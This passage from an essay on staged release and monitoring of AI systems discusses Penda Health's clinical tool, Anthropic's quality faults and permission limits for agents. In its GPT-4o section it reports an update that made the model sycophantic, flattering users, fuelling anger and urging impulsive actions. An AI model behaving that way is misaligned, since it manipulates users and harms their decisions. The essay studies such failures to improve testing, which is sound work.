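Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has used both audits and shadow operation. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and point out possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's staff audited 100 random cases soon after releasing the first version in 2024. They found no unsafe advice in 99 of the cases, and the remaining record had too little information to assess.

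A larger audit of the same version was less reassuring. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these were at least partly included in the clinicians' final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result. The physicians also judged that the tool had reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 cases.

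If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about one in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. The physicians rated only 37 of the 115 as major safety concerns, and a 99-case audit limited to those would have had an 8% chance of finding none. An organisation auditing its model should therefore decide what counts as harmful before it starts, and preferably have outsiders review some of the cases.

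In January 2025, Penda gave a new version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow operation, with its advice hidden. Physicians then rated 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the advice. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the advice had directly harmed a patient. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

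In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's most serious alerts left the flagged problem unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians in the shadow half, who never saw the alerts. Without this comparison, Penda might have credited the tool with corrections that clinicians would have made anyway. The tool also slowed down in live use when many clinicians used it at once, which hadn't happened in earlier tests.

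Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. This was sensible, because Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. But the same pressure would discourage clinicians from ignoring incorrect alerts. People in a trial can therefore learn to rely on a model before anybody has measured its rare failures.

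### An update that its test users liked

OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group, and the group liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. So did those of an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behavior of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to go ahead because users had responded positively.

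The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result, because people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. In the formula, q was close to zero, and the test counted some occurrences of the failure as successes. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the test partly measured what the model had just been trained to do. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who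 quits a job because a chatbot praised the idea may rate the answer highly that day.

OpenAI now promises to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It has also added tests for sycophancy and plans to let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback. These changes seem right, although the testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease alone isn't enough to block a release, but it could still justify holding the update at 1% of users for a few weeks before the full release, which OpenAI completed in about a day.

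### Faults that stayed hidden at a small scale

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that happened to affect only a small share of requests at first, much like a problem in the early stage of a staged release. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's servers began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. After 24 days, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic fixed it on 4 September.

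For more than three weeks, the fault affected about as much traffic as the first stage of a typical release, and nobody identified it. Users complained, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. A user whose request went to the wrong machine was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none. Two other faults with different symptoms began in late August.

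Anthropic normally tests changes on small groups of users, called canaries, and also runs benchmarks. The benchmarks didn't pick up the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules slowed the engineers down by limiting which conversations they could read. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

Seven months later, it missed three more faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to changes in the software around the model.

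| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Why Anthropic missed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Its tests showed only a slight loss of quality |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | The bug appeared only after an hour's inactivity, and two internal experiments hid it |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | Weeks of testing showed no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one |

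The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn. The agent therefore lost the record of why it had done things. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many of the staff were using a different version from the public one, so their use did not test the public version well.

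Customers bore most of the harm. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions, and that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code. Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits as compensation. It also promised that more of its staff would use the public version, and that it would gradually release any change that might make the model less capable, with minimum waiting times called "soak periods".

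These faults were far more common than one in 100,000 uses, and Anthropic still needed weeks to find some of them. A rare severe failure would produce fewer complaints to investigate, though a single deleted database is easier to recognise as a failure than a slight decline in code quality.

### Early users, late harm and fading attention

People who volunteer to try a new model are often more skilled or more interested in it than those who get it later. Random assignment, as in Nairobi, avoids this and provides a comparison group. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the new model probably isn't the cause. But even randomly chosen users send only the questions that come up during the stage, so a stage run in March won't reveal that a model fails on year-end accounts.

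Some harm also appears only after a stage has ended. If a model's summary of a contract misstates a deadline, the firm may not find out until it misses the deadline months later, when everyone is already using the model. The firm can't wait a year before every expansion, so it will usually do better to have somebody compare a sample of the summaries with the contracts during each stage. This can reveal errors before they do any harm.

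Users may also stop noticing failures during the trial. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 28 physicians at a European hospital piloted for a month and 1,028 people then used for five months. Users gave less feedback after the pilot. Yuksel thinks routine use makes people less likely to report problems, although there may also have been fewer problems to report.

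If q falls during a stage, the calculation of how long the stage should last can be wrong. Suppose users notice one failure in ten during the first ten days, and that share halves every ten days. In the stage with 100,000 uses a day and one failure in 100,000, the chance of noticing any failure within 30 days is then 83%, compared with 95% if q stays constant. The chance never rises above 86%, however long the stage lasts.

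Having people check a fixed number of randomly chosen outputs each day can reveal failures that users don't notice or report. The developer sets the number in advance and keeps to it after the full release, even if nobody complains. Checking 1,000 of the 100,000 daily uses for 30 days would cost $30,000 at $1 each. If a check catches 80% of failures, the audit has at least a 95% chance of finding any type of failure that occurs more than once in 8,000 uses. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, the chance is only 21%. Audits therefore work well for fairly common failures that go unreported, but to find the rarest ones the developer still depends on user reports and on tests aimed at likely causes.

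**Widening permissions.** A firm can also give an agent more authority only as evidence comes in. Suppose the office manager's firm will accept an average loss of ten cents per payment. If the agent can pay up to $100, it may fail at most once in 1,000 payments, and showing this takes 3,000 checked payments without a failure. At 400 invoices a day, that is about eight working days. To raise the limit to $5,000, the firm would need 150,000 such payments, which would take about a year and a half. This assumes that the agent handles large payments as well as small ones, so the firm should count large ones separately where it can.

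Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, gives a reason to doubt even a careful version of this. He predicts that companies will let agents handle software outages, and that the agents will fix many of them but one day make a complicated outage worse before a person gets involved. That person will then have to understand both the original problem and what the agents did to it. This is a prediction, not evidence, but it describes the same gap as the foreign invoices, so permission to make routine repairs shouldn't automatically extend to everything else.

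**Starting again after a change.** Pan and colleagues warn that changes can invalidate earlier evidence. Taken literally, this would require a new trial after every update. Anthropic's three changes came within six weeks, and three 30-day stages in a row would have taken three months. tianpan.co suggests using shadow operation for major changes and skipping it for small edits to a prompt. That would require less testing, but one of Anthropic's faults came from two sentences in a prompt. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" after its GPT-4o update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle.

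A reasonable compromise is to run long trials for major changes and keep the random audit running continuously, so that even a change nobody thought important gets some scrutiny. A firm that rents its model also needs a dated version that the provider won't alter, or the model may change during a trial.

Withdrawing a model works only if there is something to go back to, as OpenAI had with the previous GPT-4o. The firm that moved two of its three clerks to other jobs has no such option, so it should keep those clerks available to return at least until the last stage ends. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor models in routine use or retire them.

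### The comparison with driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a familiar example of a staged release. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its competitor Cruise withdrew its driverless service across the country in October 2023. Earlier that month, one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path, and California had suspended the company's driverless permits.

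Developers of language models could record usage the way self-driving car companies do. Companies testing these cars in California report both their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, and found that the companies ranked differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. The published stories about coding agents don't include a comparable measure of how much the agents were used.

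The same data show the limits of counting mild events. Cruise's disengagements per mile clearly fell over those two years, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. Yet Cruise was the one that lost its permits four years later. One accident can't show which company was safer, but Cruise's falling disengagement rate evidently didn't rule out an accident.

The comparison fails in three ways. A taxi company that opens in one city limits the roads, weather and traffic its cars will meet, whereas 1% of a chatbot's users can ask about anything on the first day. Crashes leave damage, witnesses and often a police report, so q is high for a taxi's worst failures, while a wrong account number from a chatbot may look like a correct one. A taxi company also has to build and maintain each car, which slows its expansion, whereas OpenAI's update reached all its users in about a day.

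A firm can get closer to the taxi companies' method by expanding task by task instead of user by user. It could start with domestic invoices, add foreign ones after a separate trial, and leave contracts for later. Ordinary software can screen out foreign invoices by reading the currency on each one, much as a car can check its position against a map. Keeping a general chatbot to approved subjects is harder, because a user can ask about an invoice in one message and about the law in the next.
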